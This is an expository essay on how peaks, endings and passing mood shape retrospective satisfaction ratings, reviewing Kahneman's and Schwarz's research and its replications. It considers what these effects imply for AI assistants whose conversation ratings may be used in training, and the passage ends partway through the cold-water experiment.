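# How Endings, Peaks and Passing Mood Shape Satisfaction Ratings, and What This Means for AI Assistants

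## What a satisfaction rating is supposed to measure

A satisfaction rating is a number that someone gives to an experience, usually after it is over, such as stars for a hotel, a score out of ten for a clinic visit, or a thumb up or down for a chat with customer support. Organisations tend to read the number as a summary of how good the experience was, but psychologists have long had reasons to doubt that it is one. Since the late 1970s they have run experiments in which small changes to people's mood appeared to shift their answers. In the 1990s Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators gathered evidence that people who judge a past episode lean heavily on its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Some of these effects were smaller in later replications. The findings also matter for AI assistants, because some assistants ask for a score when a conversation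 ends and developers can train a system on those scores.

In an invented but ordinary case, a traveller asks a rail company's chat assistant whether she can move her ticket to a later train. The assistant misreads the question and explains refunds. She rephrases, and it recites the general exchange rules, then gives her a link to a page she had already found. It ends by thanking her for her patience, complimenting her on planning ahead and wishing her a lovely trip. Then a box opens where she can rate the conversation.

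Requests to rate a conversation are fairly common. Quickchat AI's chatbot asks for a rating after its second message, after thirty minutes of inactivity, or when the user closes the chat, according to the help page *Conversation Rating*. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks users how it is doing in the current session. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, that survey is a simple product satisfaction metric, and the company cannot train its models on the answers. A conversation rating (one score for a whole conversation) may therefore be used for training or only to inform the people who run the product.

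The box takes one number, but there are several things it could measure. The traveller had a feeling at each moment of the chat, and those feelings have a total and an average. She also has a memory of the chat, which is shorter and more selective than the chat was. Psychologists study the feelings with momentary ratings, which are reports of how someone feels at one point during an experience. They study the memory with retrospective ratings, which are single judgments of the whole experience given afterwards, and the score she clicks is one of these.

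The company, by contrast, presumably wants to know whether the assistant helped her. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* says the company's main concern is whether users leave having done what they came for. The traveller did not, and her pleasure or displeasure along the way doesn't determine whether the assistant helped her.

### Experienced and remembered utility

The standard vocabulary for the gap between feeling and memory comes from *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997). Economists mostly use "utility" to mean the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices, which Kahneman and colleagues call decision utility. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used the word for pleasure and pain, which they call experienced utility. They illustrate the difference with the example of a patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. One gives him an electric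 shock whenever he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten and has no preference between them. The toasters have equal decision utility for him, even though their experienced utility is very different.

Within experience, they distinguish instant utility, how good or bad a moment feels as it happens, from remembered utility, the later evaluation of the whole episode. Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, use a simpler scheme in which experienced utility is what people feel during an event and remembered utility is what they recall of it. In their account, the four notions form a sequence. Experience becomes memory, altered by time and reinterpretation; people base their predictions on memory; and those predictions largely determine what they choose next. A bias in memory can therefore affect behaviour.

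Kahneman and colleagues also worked out how one ought to add up momentary feelings. They set three conditions. Attaching a neutral stretch, one that is neither good nor bad, leaves the total as it was. Raising the feeling at any moment never lowers the total. Replacing part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. They proved that these conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

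total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the feeling at time t and v is a rescaling function that never decreases and assigns zero to a neutral moment. In words, the total is the area under the curve of feeling. It follows that the order of the moments makes no difference to the total, and that adding a wholly pleasant stretch can never reduce it.

People's memories do not seem to work this way. In studies with cold water and with colonoscopies, Kahneman and colleagues found that people thought better of an unpleasant episode when it was prolonged by a stretch of milder discomfort at the end. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens with delight to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise. People often say that such an ending ruined the whole experience. Kahneman and Riis reply that it ruined only the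 memory, since the half hour of pleasure had already happened.

The same reasoning applies to the traveller, with good and bad swapped. A kind last message cannot make the earlier misreading less annoying, but it adds one pleasant moment to the chat and increases the area under the curve by that amount. Kahneman and Riis stress that the order of events can matter a great deal, because one event can change how the next one feels (a strenuous tennis game is less fun straight after a rich lunch). A friendly first message might make every later reply more pleasant, which would also increase the area, but the last message has no later moments in the conversation to improve.

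Kahneman and Riis write that people's evaluations of their experiences matter in their own right, because people act on them and care about the story of their lives. They explicitly withdraw Kahneman's earlier, mistaken view that memory is only a faulty instrument. They cite a study of vacations by Wirtz and others in which the enjoyment people recalled predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip, while the enjoyment they had reported during it did not.

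### A simple accounting model

The pieces can go into two lines of arithmetic:

remembered value = (a × average) + (p × peak) + (e × end)

reported score = remembered value + effect of current mood + noise

The letters a, p and e are weights that add up to one. The average is the mean of the momentary feelings, the peak is the most intense moment, good or bad, and the end is the feeling in the final moments. *From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 study in which participants moved a slider to show how they felt while watching short film clips. The researchers took the most extreme reading as the peak and the readings from the last moments as the end. The peak-end rule is the claim that the peak and end together predict retrospective ratings well. In its simplest form, a is zero and p and e are one half each.

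This model is for explanation and has not been fitted to data, though similar models have been. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) treats a user's satisfaction with a whole session as a weighted sum of their satisfaction with each turn. Each turn's weight depends on its position in the session, how satisfying it was and how long the reply was.

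The first line uses the average because a rating scale has a maximum and a total does not. A long pleasant chat has a larger total than a short one, yet both may deserve five stars. The drawback is that adding a mildly pleasant moment can lower the average. Suppose nine moments each feel like +3 on a scale from −5 to +5, and then a polite but dull goodbye feels like +1. The goodbye raises the total from 27 to 28, but lowers the average from 3 to 2.8 and the peak-end value from 3 to 2. It makes the conversation better by the total, the standard of *Back to Bentham*, and worse by the other two measures.

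The traveller's chat can be scored on the same scale, with zero as neutral. It has nine moments of equal length, eight at +1 and the misreading at −3, followed by the warm closing as a tenth moment at +2. In this example, a is one half, p and e are one quarter each, a lift in mood adds 0.20 to the score, and noise is ignored. All of these numbers are made up. The table compares the warm closing with two alternatives: the same warm remark in the middle of the chat, where its effect on her mood wears off before she answers, and a small gift that arrives after a chat with no closing but before the rating box.

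| | No closing | Warm closing | Same remark midway | Gift after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the moments | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Peak | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| End | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Remembered value | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Effect of mood | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Reported score | −0.22 | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

The closing raises the score by 0.52. Of this, 0.07 comes from the average, 0.25 from the extra weight on the end and 0.20 from mood. The remark in the middle gives her the same pleasure but raises the score by only 0.07. Other weights would split the gain differently. In the simplest form of the peak-end rule, for example, the average contributes nothing and the end contributes 0.50.

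Satisfaction ratings are very noisy in practice, at least for broad questions. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, review surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. When interviewers asked the same question twice within an hour, the answers correlated at no more than .60. A life is harder to sum up than a ten-minute chat, so the figure does not carry over to chats, but it is a reason not to read much into a single rating.

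Some of what looks like noise is systematic. Schwarz and Strack report an experiment in which students' life satisfaction had almost no correlation with how often they went on dates (−.12) when the general question came first, and a strong one (.66) when the dating question came first. Asking about helpfulness before asking for an overall score could plausibly shift the overall score in the same way, and the model has no term for that. It also has no term for differences in how people use a scale. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that predicts how a particular user would score a reply. Its predictions came closer to users' own ratings when the researchers calibrated them to each user's scale.

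A written comment may also not match the rating beside it. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) examines why fans who describe practical annoyances in a survey still rate the event highly. Drawing on older psychology, it proposes that an open question brings back specific incidents, while a rating scale calls up an overall impression shaped by the peak, the end and the person's current feelings. On that account, the traveller could write "never answered my question" and still click four stars out of five.

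### Three ways a closing can raise the score

The three parts of that 0.52 correspond to different routes from the last message to the rating box.

One way a pleasant closing can raise a rating is by making the conversation itself slightly more pleasant. Even a rater who averaged her feelings perfectly would raise her score, by 0.14 with these numbers. There is nothing wrong with this gain, and it is small because the closing is one moment among ten.

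A rating could also reflect the summary that the traveller keeps in memory. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people build a representative moment of an episode, more a collage than a snapshot, and judge the episode by it. The last message takes up more of the collage than its length would warrant. It gives her no more pleasure than in the case of added pleasure, but she remembers the conversation as better than it was.

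The last is mood at the moment of answering. According to feelings-as-information theory, people treat their current mood as evidence about what they are judging. If a compliment puts the traveller in a slightly better mood just before the rating box opens, that mood raises her score a little. Good news from a friend just before she clicked would have the same effect, even though it had nothing to do with the conversation. This would be misattribution, which means mistaking a feeling caused by one thing for a reaction to another.

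Researchers study this last route by deliberately changing people's mood before they make a judgment, a procedure called mood induction. *Use of autobiographical stimuli as a mood manipulation procedure* describes a widely used version, in which participants recall emotional memories from their own lives. An affective prime is a brief pleasant or unpleasant cue, such as a small gift or a compliment, given shortly before a judgment. Laboratory psychologists often use the term more narrowly. *Lateralized Affective Word Priming and Gender Effect* recounts the original version of one task, in which the prime was a word shown on a screen for 200 milliseconds and researchers measured how fast people then classified a second word as good or bad. *Electrophysiological Differences in the Processing of Affect Misattribution* describes a variant that is more like giving a satisfaction rating. Participants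 see an emotional picture and then a neutral symbol, often a Chinese character, and say whether they find the symbol pleasant. A pleasant picture tends to make the symbol seem more pleasant, even though researchers tell participants to ignore the picture.

A warm closing can be both a prime and an ending, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ in where the cue falls. The closing is part of the conversation, so at least the pleasure it adds belongs in a rating of the conversation. The traveller may well enjoy a gift given after the chat, but whatever it adds to her score does not reflect the chat itself, and the last column of the table has the same total, average, peak and end as the first.

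The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, points out that where an episode begins and ends is a matter of judgment. A trip to Kenya arguably includes the slide shows afterwards, and a party gives pleasure from the day the invitation arrives. If the rail company sends the traveller a voucher after the chat, the voucher is not part of the assistant's performance, though it might fairly count in a rating of the company. Read also distinguishes remembered utility, which is a measurement, from the pleasure or pain of remembering, which is a further experience. A fond memory can therefore benefit a person later. That benefit could be large for a holiday, but it is probably small for a question about a train ticket.

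With that exception, only added pleasure makes the experience better, and then only slightly. A company whose scores rise after it rewrites its goodbyes cannot tell from the scores what caused the rise, and the possible causes have different consequences. A gain through mood changes only the score, but a gain through memory can also change what people do, since they choose by what they remember. It may therefore appear in other figures that look like independent confirmation. OpenAI, for instance, also pays attention to whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, and takes that as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but some users may come back because the last minute was pleasant. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for users' long-term well-being, proposes opt-in follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. That delay would probably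 remove the effect of passing mood, but users would still answer from memory.

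## How mood at the time of asking affects reported satisfaction, 1978 to the present

In the traveller's example a better mood added 0.20 to the score, but that number was made up. Psychologists have tried to measure the real effect since 1978, usually by inducing a mood and then asking people about something unrelated, most often their lives as a whole. The early experiments reported large effects in small samples. Studies with many more people have since found small effects or none. Little of the evidence, early or late, concerns anything like a customer's score.

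### The founding experiments

The oldest experiment is also the closest to a customer survey. In a 1978 study, the psychologist Alice Isen and three colleagues gave a small gift to people in a shopping mall. In what seemed to be a separate consumer survey, the recipients then rated products they already owned, such as cars and televisions, more favourably than people who had received no gift. A gift cannot change how well a car runs, so the difference presumably came from the raters' mood. Isen and her colleagues proposed a "cognitive loop", in which a good mood makes pleasant memories easier to recall and those memories influence the judgment.

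In *Mood as Information*, written with Gerald Clore, Norbert Schwarz recalls noticing that his life looked better on some days than on others, though nothing important had changed. He did not seem to remember more good things on the good days, which made him doubt that memory explained the difference. Clore's doubts came from his research on attraction. His theory held that people come to like whoever they associate with a pleasant feeling, and he wondered why, in that case, people don't all fall in love with the paymaster. Perhaps a feeling affects an unrelated judgment only while people are unaware of where it came from.

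Their first test took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room at the University of Illinois. Students came for what they thought was a study of memory for sound. The experimenter told some that earlier participants had felt tense and depressed in the room, told others that earlier participants had felt elated there, and told the rest nothing. After listening to some piano notes, the students described a happy or a sad event from their lives in great detail, supposedly to help develop a questionnaire. Then they answered general questions, including how satisfied they were with their lives.

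Students who had described a sad event reported less satisfaction than those who had described a happy one. But sad students who could blame the room for their mood were as satisfied as happy students. A sad mood lowered satisfaction more when students had been told the room was uplifting, since they felt bad in spite of it. Happy students reported the same satisfaction whatever they were told about the room.

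Both researchers found the laboratory version somewhat artificial, so they repeated the test by telephone. Interviewers called numbers from the student directory and pretended to be calling from out of town. They called either on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey period, when students were outside playing Frisbee, or several days into a new spell of low cloud and rain. They began some calls by asking, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" and told other students outright that the study was about weather and mood.

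Students who had heard nothing about the weather rated their lives higher on sunny days than on rainy ones. When the interviewer mentioned the weather, the difference disappeared. Again, only the ratings given in a bad mood changed, with rainy-day ratings rising and sunny-day ratings staying the same. Schwarz (1989), in *Feelings as information*, notes that the students' current mood was the same whether or not the interviewer had mentioned the weather, but that mood and life satisfaction were less closely related when the interviewer had.

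Both experiments, reported in the 1983 article *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, were small. The soundproof-room experiment had 61 undergraduates and the telephone experiment had 84 respondents. Each had six groups, with about ten students per group in the first and fourteen respondents per group in the second. Other small demonstrations followed in the same decade. In the best known, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported greater well-being than people who had not.

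### Recalled reasons or present feelings

Suppose a man finds a dime, cheers up a little, and is then asked how satisfied he is with his life. Isen's group favoured an explanation called mood-congruent recall, in which he searches his memory for relevant facts and stops once he has enough to answer. His good mood makes pleasant facts easier to recall, so he judges his life from a biased sample. In the feelings-as-information account, he skips most of the search, asks himself how he feels about his life, and bases his answer on the leftover pleasure of finding the dime.

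Both accounts predict a higher answer. The stories about the room and the question about the weather can distinguish between them, because they change what people take their feeling to be evidence of without changing what they remember. A student who has just spent twenty minutes writing about a miserable event still has it in mind after hearing that the room makes people tense. If he judges his life by the memories that come to mind, the remark should not raise his rating. If he judges by how he feels, the remark gives him a reason to set the feeling aside, and his rating should recover. Students' ratings did recover, even though the procedure favoured the recall account by making them dwell on a sad memory.

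Schwarz concedes that the experiments never measured what people recalled, so mood-congruent recall may have happened without affecting the judgment. He offers two more lines of evidence against the idea that mood affects judgments through recall. If it did, a sad thought should affect judgments on its own subject more than judgments on others. Yet when Johnson and Tversky had people read a distressing account of a cancer case, readers rated the risks of accidents and divorce as higher too, by about as much as the risk of cancer. If recall were responsible, people's mood when they first learned about something should also matter. In another experiment, researchers used hypnosis to put people in a good or bad mood before they read about a stranger, then hypnotised them into the same or the opposite mood before a second judgment. The second judgment matched the second mood, with no sign of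 an effect from the first.

That last finding matters most for ratings. If it holds for conversations, a person's mood during a chat should affect the score only to the extent that it lasts until they give the rating or changes what happens in the chat.

Schwarz expects people to rely on their feelings when the judgment is itself about liking, when they have little other information, when the question is too complicated to work through piece by piece, or when they are short of time or attention. A question about one's whole life is complicated in this way, since almost everything is relevant and there is no settled way to weigh it. Questions about a particular part of life, such as work or housing, are easier to work through because people can answer from facts they know, such as their rent and their commute.

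*Soccer, rooms, and the quality of your life* (Schwarz and colleagues, 1987) tested the prediction that passing mood affects satisfaction with life in general, while people judge particular domains from what they know about them. The researchers telephoned 55 men after the live broadcasts of two matches of the 1982 football World Cup, and separately had 22 female language students sit in a pleasant or an unpleasant room for what the students took to be a test of visual imagery. Both studies supported the prediction. In the second, the room had the opposite effect on the students' satisfaction with their own housing, which those in the unpleasant room rated higher, presumably because it looked good by comparison.

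On this theory, mood should have little effect on a score for a train company's chat assistant, because the score is a very specific judgment. Isen's result is hard to explain on that view, because a car is also a specific thing and its owner knows it well. Either the gift led owners to recall their car's better days, or most owners had never formed a firm opinion of their car's record and relied on how they felt.

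### The tests in large samples

Weather lets researchers test the theory on large samples, because many national surveys ask about life satisfaction on known dates and in known places. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, compares the 1983 telephone study with this later work. In the 1983 study, average satisfaction on sunny and rainy days differed by 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Simonsohn calculates from the published test statistics that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, was about 1.69, so the gap was about one standard deviation. For comparison, he cites a gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people whose spouse died in that year.

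Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to about 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey and found that weather had roughly zero effect on life satisfaction. They knew the weather at nearly the exact time of each interview and could compare each person's answers across years, which removes about half of the variation in the answers. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless analysed answers from about a million Americans and also found no effect, even on unseasonable days or days that differed from the ones just before.

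Unlike some other studies, *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, by Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, found that day-to-day weather affected life satisfaction in two large Canadian health surveys, after controlling for income, season and local climate. The effect was larger for women and people in poor health. With samples that large, though, a statistically significant difference can be far too small to notice, and no one has since found an effect close to 1.7 points.

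In a more direct test, published in 2017, a team of psychologists ran nine direct and conceptual replications of earlier studies of mood and life satisfaction, with 118 to 401 participants each. Most of the nine showed no significant effect of mood on judgments of happiness or life satisfaction, and the significant effects were substantially smaller than those in the original research. The replications had 2,046 participants in total, compared with 222 in the four experiments of 1983 and 1987 described above, and even the smallest replication was larger than any of those four.

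Sample size also helps explain why the old effects were so large. The table shows how large a difference between two groups must be, in standard deviations, to be significant at the usual five per cent level. It assumes two equal groups for the later studies, so any that split people into more groups needed a larger difference than the table shows.

| Study | People | People per group | Smallest significant difference |
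|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled events, 1983 | 61 | about 10 | 0.90 |
| Weather calls, 1983 | 84 | 14 | 0.75 |
| Smallest of the nine replications | 118 | 59 | 0.36 |
| Middle-sized replication | 202 | 101 | 0.28 |
| Largest replication | 401 | about 200 | 0.20 |
| Australian survey | 90,000 answers | 45,000 | 0.01 |

With fourteen people in each group, a gap between sunny and rainy days would be statistically significant only if it was about 1.3 points or more. Suppose the true effect of a bad mood were a fifth of a standard deviation, or about a third of a point. A study of that size would detect it about one time in twelve, and would then overstate it by a factor of nearly four or more. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, so a literature made up of such small studies will appear to show a large effect even if the true one is slight. A rough 95 per cent interval for the 1.7-point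 gap runs from 0.4 to 3.0.

The replications could have missed a real effect, but probably only a small one. A study with two groups of 100 people would almost never miss an effect of one standard deviation and would detect one of 0.4 about four times in five, but it would usually miss one of 0.1. Together, the nine replications make the original effect sizes very hard to believe, though a small effect remains possible.

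### The defence

According to Simonsohn, Schwarz objected by email that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood, not the weather or life satisfaction, and that the large surveys did not measure mood. *Evaluating Psychological Research Requires More Than Attention to the N* (2016), Schwarz and Clore's published reply to Simonsohn's criticism, also discusses how closely weather and mood are related and how intense the mood is.

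The objection is strong against the weather surveys. Sunshine can affect a life-satisfaction rating only through mood, and weather affects mood only weakly. An online diary study that matched the entries of 1,233 people to weather-station data found that temperature, wind and sunlight affected bad moods, but the average effect was small and varied widely between people. To use invented numbers, if an ordinary sunny day raises mood by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of mood raises the rating by 0.5, then the sunny day raises the rating by only 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers could easily miss an effect that small in a survey, and failing to find it would be little evidence about how a bad mood affects ratings.

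Simonsohn considers three differences between the old study and the new ones. First, the 1983 interviewers chose days on which the weather should have mattered most, whereas the Australian survey ran all year. But the original effect came from the rainy days, not the first sunshine of spring. Those rainy days fell several days into a wet spell and were much like the days before them. Second, the Australians had answered many other questions before the one on life satisfaction, and may already have attributed their mood to something else. Simonsohn replies that the Illinois students had been awake for hours and had presumably done the same. Third, a national sample might be noisier than a student one, but this one was not, since its standard deviation was 1.52.

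He also does not reject the feelings-as-information theory. He thinks the evidence is overwhelmingly against current weather affecting reported life satisfaction, but that this does not show the theory is wrong. That seems right. The objection about weather is weaker against the nine replications, since those studied mood, but a defender of the theory could still argue that their procedures did not change people's moods enough.

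The misattribution result is harder to assess because it depends on whether the gap between sunny and rainy days shrinks when the interviewer mentions the weather. This requires comparing two differences, and with equal groups, the uncertainty about that comparison is about 1.4 times the uncertainty about either difference alone. An experiment that was barely large enough to detect the gap was therefore too small to provide much evidence about its disappearance. The logic of the manipulation is still good, and the original results fit it, but they are weaker support than one might assume from how often they were later cited.

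Researchers have nonetheless continued to cite the early findings. *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn’t*, an economics paper written well after the first large weather studies began to appear, cites the dime experiment and a similar one with a chocolate bar as established evidence that small pleasures raise reported well-being by more than their monetary value could explain.

### How stable are answers about one's life?

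The dispute about mood is part of a larger one about whether people have a settled view of their lives to report. Schwarz and Strack, whose chapter supplied the retest correlation of .60 and the dating experiment described earlier, argued that people mostly construct an answer from whatever comes to mind. *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, published on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, criticizes that chapter almost line by line. Its tone is hostile, but several of its points are statistical and can be checked.

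According to the post, a retest correlation of about .6 is ordinary for any single question, and scales that combine several questions on life satisfaction reach correlations above .8 over a month. Answers that depended mainly on passing mood could hardly be so stable. The post also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Schimmack and a colleague, which found that earlier questions had only a small effect on average. The very strong effects, including the one in the dating experiment, came from two studies by Strack and his collaborators. The broadest criticism is that an experiment that deliberately draws attention to mood or dating shows that these can affect answers, but gives little evidence that they do so in an ordinary survey.

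Later discussion has moved partly in this direction. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, a handbook chapter, says that passing cues may have some effect but are not enough to explain why well-being judgments are fairly stable over time. Some researchers now think people remember how satisfied they are with their lives, much as they remember liking a certain food, rather than working it out each time. However, when researchers asked samples of Canadian adults how they had arrived at their answers, 41 to 53 per cent of the reasons they gave referred to how they felt at the moment. Schwarz and Clore themselves warn that people's accounts of their own reasoning are not strong evidence.

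### From lives to services

The failed replications may not apply directly to customer ratings, mainly because life satisfaction is stable. A woman of forty has had years to form a view of her life and has probably stated it many times. She has no stored opinion of a chat that ended ten seconds ago and must form one on the spot, so her passing mood can affect it more easily. But the chat is short, specific and fresh in her mind, so she also has better information about it than anyone has about a whole life. Schwarz lists conditions under which people rely on their feelings. Two of them, being in a hurry and being asked how much they like something, often apply to a rating box. Complexity mostly does not, and whether she lacks information depends on the chat.

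There is little direct evidence on products. Isen's gift experiment is the clearest case, but the nine replications did not test it because they dealt with life satisfaction. It comes from the same period and style of research as the findings that later shrank. Schwarz describes a 1983 study that comes fairly close to a product rating. Clore, Schwarz and a colleague guided people through a pleasant or unpleasant fantasy about a date or a vacation, then had them read an ambiguous description of a person or a vacation resort. People in a good mood rated the resort more highly, whether they had imagined a date or a vacation. But they had never been to the resort and were judging it from a few unclear sentences.

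Studies of everyday mood have used larger samples. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports three studies, with 202, 1,065 and 524 people, in which those in a good mood judged pleasant things more likely or more typical, even things unrelated to themselves, such as good weather. The third study sampled people from across a state rather than in a laboratory. Because the studies relied on the moods people already had, we can't be sure that mood caused the judgments. Cheerful people may simply be optimists. Experiments with sweets in restaurants and classrooms, and surveys of chatbot users' moods, are closer to the situation of someone rating a service.

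These results suggest that mood has the most influence where people know least about what they are judging. The Chinese-character task from the previous section is an extreme example, because most participants have little more than a feeling to go on. A resort described in a few vague lines is a milder example. The traveller has a definite fact to judge by, since she knows she still holds a ticket for the wrong train. A user who has asked an assistant about tax law may not know whether the answer was right, so how the conversation felt could matter much more. This is an inference from the pattern, and the experiments above did not test it on services.

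The wording of the question should also matter. Leonard Martin and colleagues found that people in a happy mood gave a sad story low ratings when asked how well it had succeeded in making them sad. Schwarz and Clore interpreted this as a change in the standard people used to judge their feeling, not in the feeling itself. By the same reasoning, "How satisfied are you with this chat?" comes close to asking for a feeling, while "Were you able to change your ticket?" mostly asks for a fact, so a kind goodbye gives little help in answering it.

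A student who notices the rain has a reason to discount her gloom, because the weather has nothing to do with the quality of her life. But a traveller who notices that the assistant's compliment caused her good feeling may reasonably think the feeling belongs in her rating of the assistant, in which case drawing her attention to the source would not remove the effect. The original experiments give another reason to expect this. People discounted their bad moods when they had something else to blame, but not their good ones. Schwarz attributes this to good moods seeming to need less explanation.

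The weather study gives little support to the idea that a good mood raises satisfaction scores. Nearly all of the effect came from lower scores on rainy days. If that asymmetry is real, an assistant's cheerful closing might raise a rating less than an irritating one would lower it.

Irritation may affect unrelated judgments less than a vague low mood does. Schwarz argues that an emotion such as anger usually has an object, and people who know what they are angry about are less likely to mistake the anger for a reaction to something else. In one supporting experiment, people who recalled a sad event and then named the specific emotions they felt reported higher life satisfaction than people who instead wrote down when and where the event took place. The traveller who is angry at the assistant's misreading will probably, and fairly, rate the assistant lower for it. If she arrives in a low mood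 after a bad morning at work, she is more likely to let that lower her rating too.

If chat scores had a standard deviation of two points, the invented lift of 0.20 on the traveller's eleven-point scale would be a tenth of a standard deviation. The original experiments would have missed an effect that small nearly every time, and the nine replications would have missed it most of the time. Everything found since 2013 is compatible with an effect of that size, and also with no effect. A researcher would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a lift of 0.20 with reasonable confidence. That is out of reach for most psychology laboratories but ordinary for a company that collects ratings every day.

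## Early evidence that peaks and endings outweigh duration, 1992 to 2003

A closing can also raise a score by changing what people remember. The mood researchers altered people's mood just before asking them a question, whereas Kahneman and his collaborators recorded how people felt during an experience, often second by second, and compared that record with their later judgment. They could therefore check a rating against the experience it was meant to summarise, which nobody can do with a rating of a whole life.

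Researchers compared people's judgments with a principle called temporal monotonicity. Under this principle, a judgment of an episode should follow the total feeling over time, so extra pain at the end should make it worse and extra pleasure should make it better. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, explain the reasoning with a course of painful injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the last two is adding up the pain, and a sum of pains can only grow. An average can fall, as in the earlier example of the dull goodbye. If people judge an episode by averaging some or all of its moments, a mild stretch at the end of a bad episode will make the whole seem better.

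### Judging someone else's discomfort

In 1992 Varey and Kahneman used hypothetical episodes to find the first evidence that adding discomfort can make an episode seem less bad. They showed people short series of numbers, supposedly the discomfort ratings that another person had given every five minutes while standing in an awkward position or listening to a loud drill. The ratings ran from 0 to 10, and the episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes. Asked how bad each episode had been as a whole, participants reliably judged 2-5-8-4 to be less bad than 2-5-8, although it has the same ratings plus five more minutes of discomfort.

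| | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Sum of the ratings | 15 | 19 |
| Average | 5 | 4.75 |
| Peak | 8 | 8 |
| End | 8 | 4 |
| Peak-end average | 8 | 6 |

The sum goes up, as monotonicity requires, while the peak-end average drops by two points and the plain average by a quarter of a point. This one comparison suggests that people were not adding up the discomfort, but it can't show whether they averaged every moment or only the worst and the last.

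When Fredrickson and Kahneman reanalysed the full set of series, an equal weighting of peak and end accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in people's judgments, and duration added only 3 per cent. They named this pattern the "peak & end rule".

Fading memory is an unlikely explanation here, since participants were judging a few numbers they had just seen. How they made the judgment mattered more. Kahneman and colleagues reported in *Back to Bentham* that people who compared a long and a short profile directly almost always preferred the short one, but broke the rule when they judged a series of profiles one at a time. Users who fill in a rating box at the end of a chat also judge one episode at a time.

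### Film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman next studied how people judge their own experiences. Thirty-two students watched sixteen short plotless films, twelve of them test films. Six test films were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each test film had a short version and a version about three times as long, and each student saw half the films short and half long. While watching, the students reported their feelings with the slider described in the first section. After each film, they marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or displeasure they had felt overall.

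For pleasant films, the short versions scored 49.7 on average and the long ones 52.9, a difference well within chance. Students rated the long unpleasant films worse than the short ones, at 65.3 against 55.2, but their discomfort had also climbed as these films went on, so the long versions had worse peaks and worse endings. After controlling for peak and end, the researchers found almost no relationship between length and overall ratings, with correlations of .06 for pleasant films and −.02 for unpleasant ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman call this duration neglect, meaning that the length of an episode has little or no independent effect on how people judge it afterwards.

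The long versions of two pleasant films, one of a puppy and one of waves on a beach, scored 3 and 6 points lower than the short versions. Students enjoyed nearly all of the extra footage, so these scores also violated monotonicity. However, only sixteen people saw each version, so gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

The film study is better evidence for peaks than for endings. For pleasant films, the ending helped predict the overall rating beyond what the peak predicted. For unpleasant films, it added nothing detectable, and the peak alone (.76) predicted ratings slightly better than peak and end together (.69). This is partly because the researchers chose films whose content hardly changed, and discomfort tended to build, so the worst moment usually came close to the end. Peak and end correlated at .91 for these films, which makes their effects very hard to separate.

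In a second study, 96 students watched the same films without using the slider and then ranked them for a future videotape. Half knew about the ranking in advance. Among those who did not, length had less effect on the rankings of unpleasant films, with a correlation of .12 against .24, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The delay also moved the puppy and the penguins up in the rankings of pleasant films and the waves down. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that students who ranked from memory were judging the idea of a puppy with a flower, which is more appealing than the idea of waves, whatever the films had been like to watch.

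An earlier experiment by Fredrickson is closer to a conversation with an assistant. Participants talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Some believed the contact would end that day, and others expected it to continue on another day. Those who thought it was over judged the whole relationship much as they had felt during the last session, but those who expected to meet again did not show this pattern. The last session was equally recent for both groups, so a recency effect, or extra weight on the latest parts of a sequence, should have appeared in both. The extra weight seems to have depended on believing that the contact had ended. Users who see a chat as one of many with the same assistant might therefore give its last message less weight, though participants in this experiment were not rating a service.

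### Cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked people to choose which of two pains to go through again. Thirty-two male students put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps gradually warmed the water to about 15 °C. Some did the short trial first and others the long one, with seven minutes of paperwork after each. The students believed the study was about differences between their hands. They expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

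The extra half minute was still painful. On a scale from 0 to 14, discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and in the longer trial it then fell by an average of 2.65 points as the water warmed. Yet 22 of the 32 students (69 per cent) chose to repeat the longer trial.

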